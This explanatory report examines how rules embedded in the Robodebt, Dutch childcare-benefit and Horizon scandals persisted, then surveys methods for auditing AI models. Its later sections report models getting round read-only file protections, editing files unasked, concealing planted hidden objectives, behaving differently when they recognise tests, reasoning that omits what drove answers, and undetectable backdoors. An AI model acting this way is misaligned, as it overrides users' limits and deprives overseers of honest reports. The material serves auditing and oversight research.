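Subpostmasters are self-employed people who run local post offices under contract. From 1999, they kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally treated it as the subpostmaster's debt, and often as a sign of theft. The Post Office could prosecute subpostmasters itself. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage* puts convictions at about six a year before Horizon, and its figures work out to around 50 a year afterwards.

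English law helped the Post Office in court. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law. The repeal left in place an old presumption that a machine was in order unless somebody produced evidence that it was not. Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, traces this presumption to a rule about mechanical instruments. The Post Office had supported the change when the commission consulted on it in 1995, and called the existing requirement "somewhat onerous".

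The presumption probably mattered more before trial than during it, since prosecutors no longer had to prepare evidence that Horizon worked, and a defendant who blamed the computer had to find the fault herself. According to Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, nobody is known to have quoted the presumption in any subpostmaster's case. Even under section 69, the Post Office might have met the requirement with a witness who knew little about software, because in 1993 the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for a shop's tills.

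Few subpostmasters could rebut the legal presumption that the Horizon computer system was working correctly. They could not observe the effects of its bugs and had no evidence to challenge it with, as Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal?* explains. Seema Misra, who ran a post office in Surrey, blamed the system at her trial in 2010 and went to prison. According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, the Post Office knew of bugs that a subpostmaster would not notice but did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted.

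Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in May 2009. The Post Office later hired independent investigators, Second Sight, and dismissed them in 2015. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office spent more than £100 million fighting the subpostmasters' group lawsuit, *Bates v Post Office*. The claimants obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted handing over. Mr Justice Fraser ruled in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon could have caused the apparent shortfalls.

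The presumption remained in force after the ruling. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on it in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69 in February 2026, then withdrew the amendment in the hope that the government would offer an alternative. In March she proposed another version, also on Parallel Parliament, that would have abolished the presumption and required the courts to write rules for challenging computer evidence. In the site's record of the March debate, other peers thanked the minister for her work on changes to court procedure but complained that the presumption would remain.

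Restoring the old law might not help much with newer systems. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, argued in its *submission in response to call for evidence* that section 69 and the presumption are outdated because police now use models that output probabilities. Such a model can be technically "operating properly" and still be wrong about a particular suspect.

### Why the rules lasted so long

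The three rules ended within about three months of one another by coincidence, but the time between the first public alarm and each rule's end varied a good deal.

| | Robodebt | Childcare benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rule was | Software and departmental practice | Office practice, approved by the highest administrative court | Debt-recovery practice, supported by a legal presumption |
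| What an individual had to prove | Earnings in each fortnight, years later | Payment of the full parental share | A fault in a system she could not inspect |
| First public alarm | Late 2016 | August 2017 | May 2009 |
| End of the rule | November 2019 | October 2019 | December 2019, four years after the Post Office stopped prosecuting |

Hidden technical details explain part of the delay in the Horizon affair, where the bugs were hard to see and Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. They explain very little of the delay in Robodebt, where anyone could check the arithmetic. That scheme ran for almost three years after critics had publicly explained what was wrong with it. In the Dutch case, nobody outside the office could see how the model scored applications, but parents received letters demanding full repayment, which they could show to a lawyer.

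Withheld records seem to have hindered outsiders more than lack of access to the software. In each affair, somebody inside or close to the organisation had written the problem down early: the government lawyers in 2014, Palmen in 2017 and the Fujitsu engineers who kept the error log. Outsiders mostly obtained those papers only once a court, a parliament or a commission was demanding documents.

It is harder to judge how far officials simply trusted the routine. Some Australian officials clearly had reason not to, since the Royal Commission found that they had ignored legal warnings. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* makes the stronger claim that they went ahead knowing the scheme was unlawful. But the Dutch judges who upheld the recovery practice had no money at stake and nothing to hide. The Council of State reviewed its own rulings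 in 2021 and admitted that it had kept to its strict approach for too long. Judges and juries in England also convicted people on Horizon's figures without any wish to protect the Post Office.

The burden of proof made that trust hard to challenge. Most people do not have payslips from five years ago and cannot find a bug in a national accounting system, so they paid. To people inside the organisation, each payment looked like another debt correctly identified. Several subpostmasters remembered the Post Office telling them that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon, and none of them could check this until they found one another.

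### Repairing past decisions

Ending the rules did not repair the decisions already made under them, and the three governments went about the repairs in quite different ways.

Reversal was easiest in Australia because the department had a record of every debt it had raised and could refund people without waiting for them to apply. The New Daily (2023) reported that the scheme had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes the settlement of a group lawsuit. The government accepted that debts based only on averaging were "not validly made" and agreed not to pursue any of the 433,000 people with such debts. It also paid A$112 million, which the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as covering legal costs and interest for some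 members of the group, while Amato's interest came to $92.

A refund with interest covers the money lost but not the fear of a debt collector or bankruptcy, and the Royal Commission linked the scheme to several suicides. After the commission uncovered new evidence, the victims appealed against the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* noted that the courts still had to approve it. The Independent put the total at about A$2.4 billion, including A$1.76 billion in cancelled and refunded debts.

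The Dutch government has found it much harder to compensate parents for the harm to their lives. About 69,000 people applied. By February 2026 officials had assessed all of them and recognised just over 43,000 as victims, according to *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (Rijksoverheid, 2026), a government announcement. Each victim gets back the money wrongly collected and receives at least €30,000 in total, with an average of about €40,000. Around 7,400 parents had objected to their assessments.

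Parents who lost a job or a house can claim additional compensation. By March 2026, about 19,000 had done so and 3,300 had received a payment (Rijksoverheid, 2026, *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes*). Some 9,000 parents were waiting for a commission to work out their actual losses, which would have taken another 15 years, so the government asked them to choose one of two quicker schemes that mostly pay fixed amounts. One of these, run by a foundation, was settling about 300 cases a month in September but needed to settle 675 a month to meet the government's target of the end of 2027 (Hart van Nederland, 2026, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*). In October, the government sent parliament a bill that sets out the steps and deadlines more clearly (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire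 verduidelijken*).

Joop's *Waarom dit geen compensatie is, maar onvolledig rechtsherstel*, an opinion piece, objects that fixed amounts treat a family with two bad years like one with sixteen. The payments can also go to people the rule never hurt. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people close to the assessments, reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that the ministry will not ask for the money back. If the figure is right, the errors cost at least €600 million, at €30,000 or more per parent, and the extra cases delayed help for the real victims.

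Several families in the affair had children taken into care, a loss that no payment can make up for. In September, EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that the government had promised to reassess all of these children's files but would not do so for now.

In Britain the main obstacle to undoing the convictions was their number. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 in April 2021, but every appeal needed its own lawyers and papers, and three years later most of those convicted had still not cleared their names. In May 2024 Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed every conviction that met certain criteria, including when the offence took place, what type it was, who prosecuted it and whether the branch used Horizon. Flinders, in *UK government risks 'perpetuating' Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*,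 puts the number at about 900. No court looked at the evidence in these cases, and ministers accepted that the Act would probably clear some guilty people, which they thought better than leaving hundreds of innocent people to wait.

People whose cases fall just outside the Act's conditions still have to wait. Some subpostmasters used an earlier accounting program, Capture, in the 1990s. Investigators found a reasonable likelihood that it too had caused false shortfalls, but the 29 people known to have been prosecuted must appeal one at a time, using papers more than 25 years old. The Post Office opposes the appeals that have reached the court so far. Its chairman argued that there seems to be other evidence against those defendants, but the government's advisory board rejected that view in June 2026 (Flinders, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*). The Act also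 left out about 100 prosecutions by the benefits department, which was still reviewing them in July, according to Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

### Corrections that attract less attention

Robodebt, the Dutch affair and Horizon are famous because so much went wrong, so we cannot tell from them how often organisations find an embedded rule and correct it without a scandal. An office that notices a bad habit early and contacts the few people affected will not appear in any inquiry's report, and nobody counts such offices.

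In late 2019 National Australia Bank told the Australian employment regulator that it had been underpaying its staff, according to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *14 yıl boyunca maaşları eksik yatıran dev banka*. The causes included old payroll software, poor records of working hours and misapplied employment agreements, some going back to 2012. The bank owed 65,999 current and former employees about $169 million, including interest and pension contributions. Individual amounts ranged from $5 to $87,000.

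The bank reported the problem itself, cooperated with the regulator and had payroll records to work from. Even so, it took seven years to notice the problem, and almost seven years later, in 2026, it had not finished paying. Any money owed to former employees it cannot find will go into a government account for unclaimed funds.

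## What can questioning a model reveal about the rules it has learned?

An outsider who questions the benefits office's model should use more than the office's old files, because a model can match the clerks' decisions in all of those files while following a different rule.

Suppose that in the 50,000 old files, the applicants with a gap of more than 30 days were exactly those with more than three addresses. The clerks refused these people because of the gap, but a model could have learned to check only the number of addresses.

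| Gap above 30 days | More than three addresses | In the old files | Answer if the model checks the gap | Answer if the model checks the addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Refuse | Refuse |
| No | No | Yes | Grant | Grant |
| Yes | No | No | Refuse | Grant |
| No | Yes | No | Grant | Refuse |

The two rules differ only on the kinds of file the office has never seen. Two more rules fit the old files, one that refuses when both conditions hold and one that refuses when either does. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several explanations equally well. The problem grows quickly as claims become more complicated. Ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways, and if the old files cover 1,000 of them, about 16.8 million rules (2^24) fit the files perfectly.

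Checking the addresses would be a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of the term. Some call a feature a shortcut if it gives accurate answers on data like the training data but fails when the data change. Others call it a shortcut only if it has no causal connection with the right answer. An auditor can test for the first kind with queries alone, but to test for the second she also has to know whether the feature and the right answer are causally connected.

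Developers usually test a model on examples kept out of training. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), which deals with programs that detect fake news and sarcasm, explains that this cannot expose a shortcut because the training and test data both contain it. The tester has to break the link between the shortcut and the correct answer. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does this for models that choose actions from images and an instruction. It pairs an instruction with a visual cue that accompanied a different task in training, and counts how often the model attempts the task that matches the cue. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), a planted signal agreed with the correct answer throughout training. When the experimenters broke that link, models that wrote out their reasoning often gave the answer that matched the signal.

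In the benefits office example, the auditor would write some claims with a long gap and one address, and others with no gap and five addresses. As with tests on people, she has to suspect that addresses matter before she can test for them.

### Changing one detail at a time

Matched inputs are identical except for one feature, like the résumés that economists sent to employers under different names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) repeated that experiment on 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real American job advertisements, answering yes or no on whether to offer a telephone interview. One candidate in each pair had a Black name and the other had a white name.

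The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs, which add nothing to the gap. In the remaining 1,396 pairs, it chose the white candidate 953 times and the Black candidate 443 times, a difference of 510, or 2.12% of all pairs. If names made no difference, the white candidate should win about half of these, or 698, give or take about 19, but the actual number was 255 higher.

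None of the 13 later models clearly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 percentage points, though two of those results could be chance given how many models the experiment covered. An office that replaces an audited model with a newer version therefore can't assume that the old result still applies.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no clear effect of names. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models and made 36 planned comparisons between groups. At the usual 5% standard, about two of the 36 comparisons would look significant by chance, so they applied a stricter standard, and none met it. To test their method, they also added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. The method measured a large disparity of 0.50 places as 0.48 but could not reliably detect the smallest ones,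 so small biases remain possible. The results are hard to compare with those of Gao and colleagues because only one of the five models was in both experiments.

The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their names. When a model ranked four people, the one listed first gained 0.11 places on average. An auditor who always listed the white candidate first could easily mistake this for racial bias. When the four applications differed only in the candidate's name, the models ranked everyone equally, as they did when only a hobby differed. When asked in a separate session what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The informative rankings came from applications that varied in quality, with the names balanced across them.

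A name is also only one way to indicate race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work by Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. The direction of the apparent bias also depended on the cue.

### How many questions are enough?

Suppose the benefits model has a strange rule that affects 1 claim in 10,000. If the auditor sends n random claims, her chance of meeting the rule at least once is:

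1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

With 10,000 claims, her chance of triggering the rule at least once is about 63%, and she needs about 30,000 to reach 95%. An office that decides a million claims a year would apply the rule to about 100 people. Even if she triggers the rule, she may not notice, because one wrong refusal among 30,000 answers looks like any other refusal. The calculation also assumes that her invented claims resemble real ones. If the rule concerns applicants who have lived on a boat and she never invents one, she won't find it however many claims she tries.

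A common rule with a modest effect is a different problem. Suppose the model approves 70% of claims from one group and 60% of equally good claims from another. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of answers she needs from each group is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.6)² = 353

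The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The terms in the second bracket measure how much yes-or-no answers vary by chance. A slightly more exact formula gives 356, so she would plan for about 360. Each answer should be about a different claim, because asking about one claim 360 times shows only how the model treats that claim. Smaller differences need far more answers. For 65% against 60%, the same formula gives about 1,470 per group.

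Auditors need considerably fewer candidates if they use matched pairs. Detecting GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 percentage points would take about 8,700 unrelated candidates in each group, if half of them got an interview. About 1,000 matched pairs would have been enough, because only 5.8% of the pairs got different answers.

### Changes that should not matter

Auditors often do not know the right answer to an invented claim. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by comparing the model's answers with each other. The tester changes an input in a way that should either not affect the answer or shift it in a known direction, then checks the result. For example, if the model grants a claim, it should still grant the claim when the addresses appear in reverse order. Testers call each such expectation a metamorphic relation.

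*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) collected 191 relations for language tasks and used 36 of them to run about 561,000 tests on three models. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an article from the same group, reports an average failure rate of 18%, with rates of up to 80% for individual relations. The models included GPT-4 and LLaMA 3, so newer ones may do better. Some of the failures were false alarms, because rewording a sentence can change its meaning. For example, replacing "left the flat in May" with "gave up the flat in May" may change a fact that matters legally.

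Relations based on physics are easier to verify. Peng and Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, examined neural networks that predict how to run an electricity grid cheaply. Renumbering the grid's junctions in the data file does not change the grid, so the predictions should be the same once the old numbers are restored. Peng and Nair applied 13 relations of this sort to 17 configurations, and each configuration failed at least six. Fifteen configurations had random weights and tested whether a design guarantees consistency whatever it learns. The other two were trained models that their developers had released. Peng and Nair had to read the code of one trained model to trace failures to a probable indexing bug and three choices in how the software prepares its data.

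One failed test proves that an answer depends on something irrelevant, but a pass covers only the inputs that the tester tried. A model that refuses every claim with a 45-day gap would still pass any number of tests that shuffle addresses or reword sentences. To catch it, the auditor needs a test based on the office's own policy. The director's sentence that a gap never counts against the applicant works well, because it means that the model should still grant a claim after the auditor adds a gap to it.

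### Fitting a formula to the answers

Regression formulas can recover a model's habits from its outputs, just as they recovered clinical psychologists' habits from their old ratings. The fitted formula is called a surrogate. With a model, the auditor can also choose which cases to test.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had an AI model do the questioning. They trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about the patient, then made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as treating old age as protective. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could send invented patients to each model and see only the predictions. It had to write a surrogate to approximate the model and list the model's problems.

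Astra's surrogates reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' scores on average, while an analyst's simpler formula reproduced 95.9%. Astra's typically had 128 terms against the analyst's 42, too many for a doctor to take in at a glance. Even a surrogate that reproduced 99.9% of the variation could miss a rule that affects 1 patient in 10,000, because so few cases hardly change the total.

Astra audited each flawed model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. A script written by the researchers found all 24 flaws, but they knew what kinds to look for. Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of flaw, so we can't tell from this experiment how well it would find other kinds.

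Astra reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small effects, but 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. Astra also reported at least one problem in 21 of its 24 audits of models with no planted flaw. Anyone using such an auditor would have to check its claims, but could do so with more queries to the same model.

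A surrogate may predict decisions well but still misrepresent the reasons for them, as with the formulas for human judges. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examined the related practice of studying an open model as a stand-in for a closed one. Two models could give similar answers while relying on different parts of the input.

### Letting another model ask the questions

Automated agents can test a model in many more situations than a person would. In October 2025, Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, released Petri, a tool in which an auditor model receives a short description of a scenario and acts it out with the model under test. The auditor plays both the user and any software the model tries to use, and a third model, the judge, scores the conversation. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that testing 14 leading models with 111 scenarios brought out deception and attempts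 to undermine oversight.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used two auditor models, each of which acted out 181 scenarios with every tested model. Three judges then scored the 362 conversations for each tested model. The scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their size depends on how many scenarios invite bad behaviour. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others will see its results as neutral.

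Auditor models can write implausible scenarios, so Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, had an auditor model continue each of 100 real programming sessions. They tested three models in three situations, for a total of 900 audits. In one situation, the user only asked questions, such as why a program was slow. Kimi K3 edited files anyway in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6.

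In another situation, the model needed to change a file that was set to read-only. Each of the three models got round the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. Lim and Neo then repeated the sessions with a written instruction that such files must stay as they are. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped trying to get round the protection, but Kimi K3 still tried in 13 sessions, sometimes after quoting or acknowledging the instruction. A reviewer who read only the written instructions would have expected the same behaviour from all three.

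The judge in these experiments was a DeepSeek model, which may have affected the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A person who checked 30 cases without seeing the judge's verdicts agreed with the judge wherever the evidence allowed a decision, except in three of the ten sessions with questions only. In those three, the model had edited only comments or documentation, and the judge had counted that as an edit.

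To learn how much investigating agents miss, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit to it. An agent that could only chat with a model, and was allowed ten guesses, identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts. The best additional black-box tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger investigator might find more. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that results can also depend on the background material the auditor model receives.

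### Asking the model for its reasons

Many language models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the benefits model wrote "the gap is 45 days, so I should refuse", the auditor's work would be much easier. But the written reasoning may not reveal the rule the model used, just as the passers-by who chose stockings by position gave other reasons that sounded sensible.

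In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what changed their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and looked at cases where adding the hint made the model switch to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

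*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compared models' accounts of their choices with a surrogate, a regression fitted to their past choices. The models chose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. The regression predicted new choices 80.4% of the time. When asked which attribute had mattered most, the models named the one with the most weight in the regression 61.0% of the time.

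Some mismatches were close calls, and disagreement fell to 11% where one attribute clearly dominated. Freedman and Toni also took 314 cases where the two sources disagreed and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute the regression identified changed the model's choice in 59% of cases, while removing the one the model named changed it in 36%. The model's account was informative, but the regression was the better guide. The study used fairly small models and artificial choices, so the exact figures may not carry over to benefit claims.

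*Self-Interpretability* (2025) concludes, more optimistically, that models can describe the processes behind their decisions. The researchers trained models to give particular weights to the attributes of a choice, used 5,000 decisions to estimate the weights the models actually applied, and asked the models to report those weights.

Developers still rely on chains of thought. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that OpenAI uses them to catch misbehaviour in its models. They argue that complete faithfulness, where the text contains everything that affected the answer, is too strict a standard and perhaps impossible to measure. They focus instead on monitorability, which is whether a reader can use the text to predict a given feature of the model's behaviour. For example, a model doing long multiplication may leave out that 2 × 2 = 4, but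 a reader who knows this can still follow the calculation.

That standard suits a company watching for cheating, but it is less useful to someone who was refused a benefit and wants to know whether the reason in her letter was the real one.

Guan and colleagues wrote that this safeguard works only as long as the reasoning stays informative and readable, so OpenAI aims to avoid strong training pressure on the text itself. The company also promised to publish monitorability results for its future reasoning models for as long as it depends on the method. However, monitorability is difficult to measure. One of OpenAI's tests runs a model 30 times with a change to the problem and 30 times without it, then checks whether a reader of the reasoning can detect the effect. When the change has no real effect, chance still produces an apparent one in about half of problems, and the reasoning contains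 no sign of it. These false effects had made one model's reasoning seem to become less informative during training. OpenAI now uses 18 of the 30 runs to decide whether an effect exists and the other 12 to measure it. With that correction, the later stages of training had too few real effects to report a result.

### Behaviour that queries may not reach

Many capable models recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a good test result may overstate how well a model behaves in ordinary use. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant behaviours that no practical number of queries can reveal. This matters when the reviewer has reason to distrust whoever trained the model, but it should not be a problem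 with the 30-day rule, which the model picked up by accident from the clerks' decisions.

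## What does examining a model's internals add?

A reviewer with white-box access can record the benefits model's activations while it processes a claim. For every word in the claim, she gets a list of several thousand numbers at each of the model's layers. The numbers have no labels, so she needs a tool to interpret them.

### Testing for one fact with a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. To find out whether the benefits model registers long gaps, the auditor could write 2,000 claims, half of them with a gap of more than 30 days, and record one activation for each. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number in the activation (h₁, h₂ and so on) by a weight of its own and adds up the results:

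score = b + w₁ × h₁ + w₂ × h₂ + …

probability of a long gap = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Training adjusts b and the weights until the probability is high for the claims with long gaps and low for the rest. A score of 2, for example, gives a probability of 0.88. With thousands of weights, a probe can fit 2,000 claims by chance, so the auditor should test it on claims she kept out of training.

If the probe works on new claims, the activations contain information about the gap, but the model may not use that information in its decision. A model that processes dates accurately would probably represent a long gap even if it refused people only for having many addresses. To find out whether the gap affects the decision, the auditor has to change the gap in the claim, or shift the activation along the probe's weights, and check whether the answer changes. She also has to think of gaps before she can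 probe for them, just as she did when she wrote test claims.

Probes take little compute to run, so they are suitable for monitoring a model for a known problem. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier research in which probes detected when a model with a planted backdoor was about to act on it.

### Splitting activations into features

With a sparse autoencoder, the auditor does not have to choose a concept in advance. The method rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions:

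activation ≈ baseline + f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + …

Each d is a direction, a fixed list of numbers as long as the activation. Each f is a strength, zero or above, that differs from one activation to the next. There may be tens of thousands of directions, but nearly all the strengths are zero for any one activation. The training software finds the directions by going through a large collection of activations and making this total as small as it can:

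squared difference between the activation and the sum + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The second part penalises using many directions, and λ sets how heavily. Suppose an activation is (3, 4), and the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The sum could use 3 of the first and 4 of the second, for a total strength of 7, or 5 of the third alone. Both sums equal the activation exactly, but the third direction alone gives a smaller penalty.

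A person or another model then reads the passages on which a direction is strongest and gives it a label, such as "home addresses". Researchers call the labelled direction a feature. The auditor gets a list of features for each word but still has to work out which ones matter, since "home addresses", "dates" and "rejection letters" might be active on any refused claim. She can test a feature by setting its strength to zero and checking whether the model still refuses the claim. A label can be wrong or too broad, and a concept that was rare in the autoencoder's training text may have no feature.

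### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

The benefits office fine-tuned an existing language model, so an auditor could run the original and fine-tuned versions on the same texts and subtract one set of activations from the other. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, did this with 10,000 web passages. They averaged the differences over the first few words of each passage, translated the average into candidate words, and had another model count how many related to the fine-tuning. Narrow fine-tuning can leave such traces even when the model reads unrelated text. Researchers can also amplify the difference and add it to the activations while the model writes, a technique called steering, which can make the model bring up its training in answer to unrelated questions.

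For the benefits model, the words might be "address", "claim" and "refuse". Any model fine-tuned on benefit files could produce those words, whether or not it had learned the 30-day rule. The auditor also needs a copy of the original model, and the comparison won't reveal a fault the original already had.

### Putting activations into words

A language model's last step converts its final activations into a score for every possible next word. The logit lens applies that step to activations from earlier layers to list words the model may go on to output. The Jacobian lens, a 2026 refinement, corrects for how activations change between layers.

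Newer tools produce whole sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, which the auditor inserts into its input. A natural-language autoencoder consists of two models. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained the two together and scored them like this:

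score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations / average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect score is 1, and theirs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

That score doesn't measure whether the description is true. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. An auditor could therefore give some weight to an incomplete address history if it appeared repeatedly in the descriptions of a refused claim, but would need to check a single mention of "30 days". The question put to an activation oracle can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded their questions slightly, the scores of the oracles they had trained changed by about 10%.

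### The 2025 auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an auditing game, in which investigators examine a model with a planted flaw. One group trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective, and four other groups tried to discover it.

The objective concerned reward models, which imitate human judgement and score a chatbot's answers during training. The first group invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude on documents that presented the errors as real, including accounts of a fictional Oxford study, and then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors. It also exploited the other five. The researchers concluded that it had learned a general aim, to do whatever reward models score highly. They trained it never to reveal this aim.

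The teams had different levels of access. One had neither the weights nor the training data and could only send the model prompts. After a period of open investigation, every team was told one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain what caused it and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause.

The three teams with training data succeeded. Their methods included collecting odd answers, asking the model to rate its own character, and starting its reply with a phrase about what it should not mention, which sometimes led it to write about reward models. The teams found the few documents that described the 52 errors, which gave them the whole list. One researcher on the fastest team found the documents in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. They gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until one led to the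 documents.

When Anthropic searched the training data for texts similar in meaning to the same sentence, it found the documents just as well as the autoencoder had, so finding them did not require examining the model's internals. The autoencoder did have an advantage when the starting point was a recipe for a chocolate omelette. A search for similar texts returned more recipes, while the features active during the recipe included some for reward-model errors. Switching those features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

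The fourth team could collect strange recipes, but the recipes contained no hint of the fictional study behind them, and training had made the model conceal the connection. Anthropic considers access to the training data crucial to the result, though it warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. Real training data may not contain a few documents that explain the model's behavior. In the benefits office, the rule would leave a trace only in the 50,000 decisions.

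The fourth team lacked both weights and data, so we can't tell from the game which it needed more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later repeated the audit with AI investigators and varied what each could use. Investigators with a natural-language autoencoder could find the cause without any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not help. The result depended on the layer, because the output of a natural-language autoencoder trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from activations. Investigators with all the training data mostly searched the later stages of training, so they did worse than those with only the part that included the fictional study.

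Outsiders can now practise auditing on a similar model, which Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They built it from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. In the original experiment, the model revealed something about reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when it completed a text about "the assistant". In the replication, both rates were close to zero after the model was trained to conceal its objective. One feature of an existing sparse autoencoder was active both when the model exploited the errors and when it processed the documents that described them. However, in the original Llama the same feature responds to chemistry terms and other technical text, and nobody ran an auditing game to test whether an auditor would recognise the feature's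 importance.

### Did the tools help in AuditBench?

The AuditBench investigator, which identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of attempts through chat alone, also tried five tools that use a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues had planted each of the 14 behaviours in four ways, giving 56 models. Half of the models learned the behaviour from conversations in which an assistant showed it, and half from 40,000 documents that described it. The models then learned to conceal it, either by imitating discreet answers or by a method that also penalised revealing ones. The investigator examined every model 16 times with each tool.

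| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned concealment | Investigator's success with internal tools, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | 46.9%, up from 40.2% by chat alone |
| Conversations | Imitation | About 34%, the same as by chat alone |
| Documents | Imitation and penalties | 3.5 percentage points lower than by chat alone |
| Conversations | Imitation and penalties | 3.8 percentage points lower than by chat alone |

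Activation oracles were among the better internal tools. Steering the models towards honesty was the worst, and cut the investigator's overall success to 22.3%. Steering often produced false confessions of faults, which the investigator wasted time on. The best black-box tool, which had the model continue pieces of text, succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on the models trained on documents.

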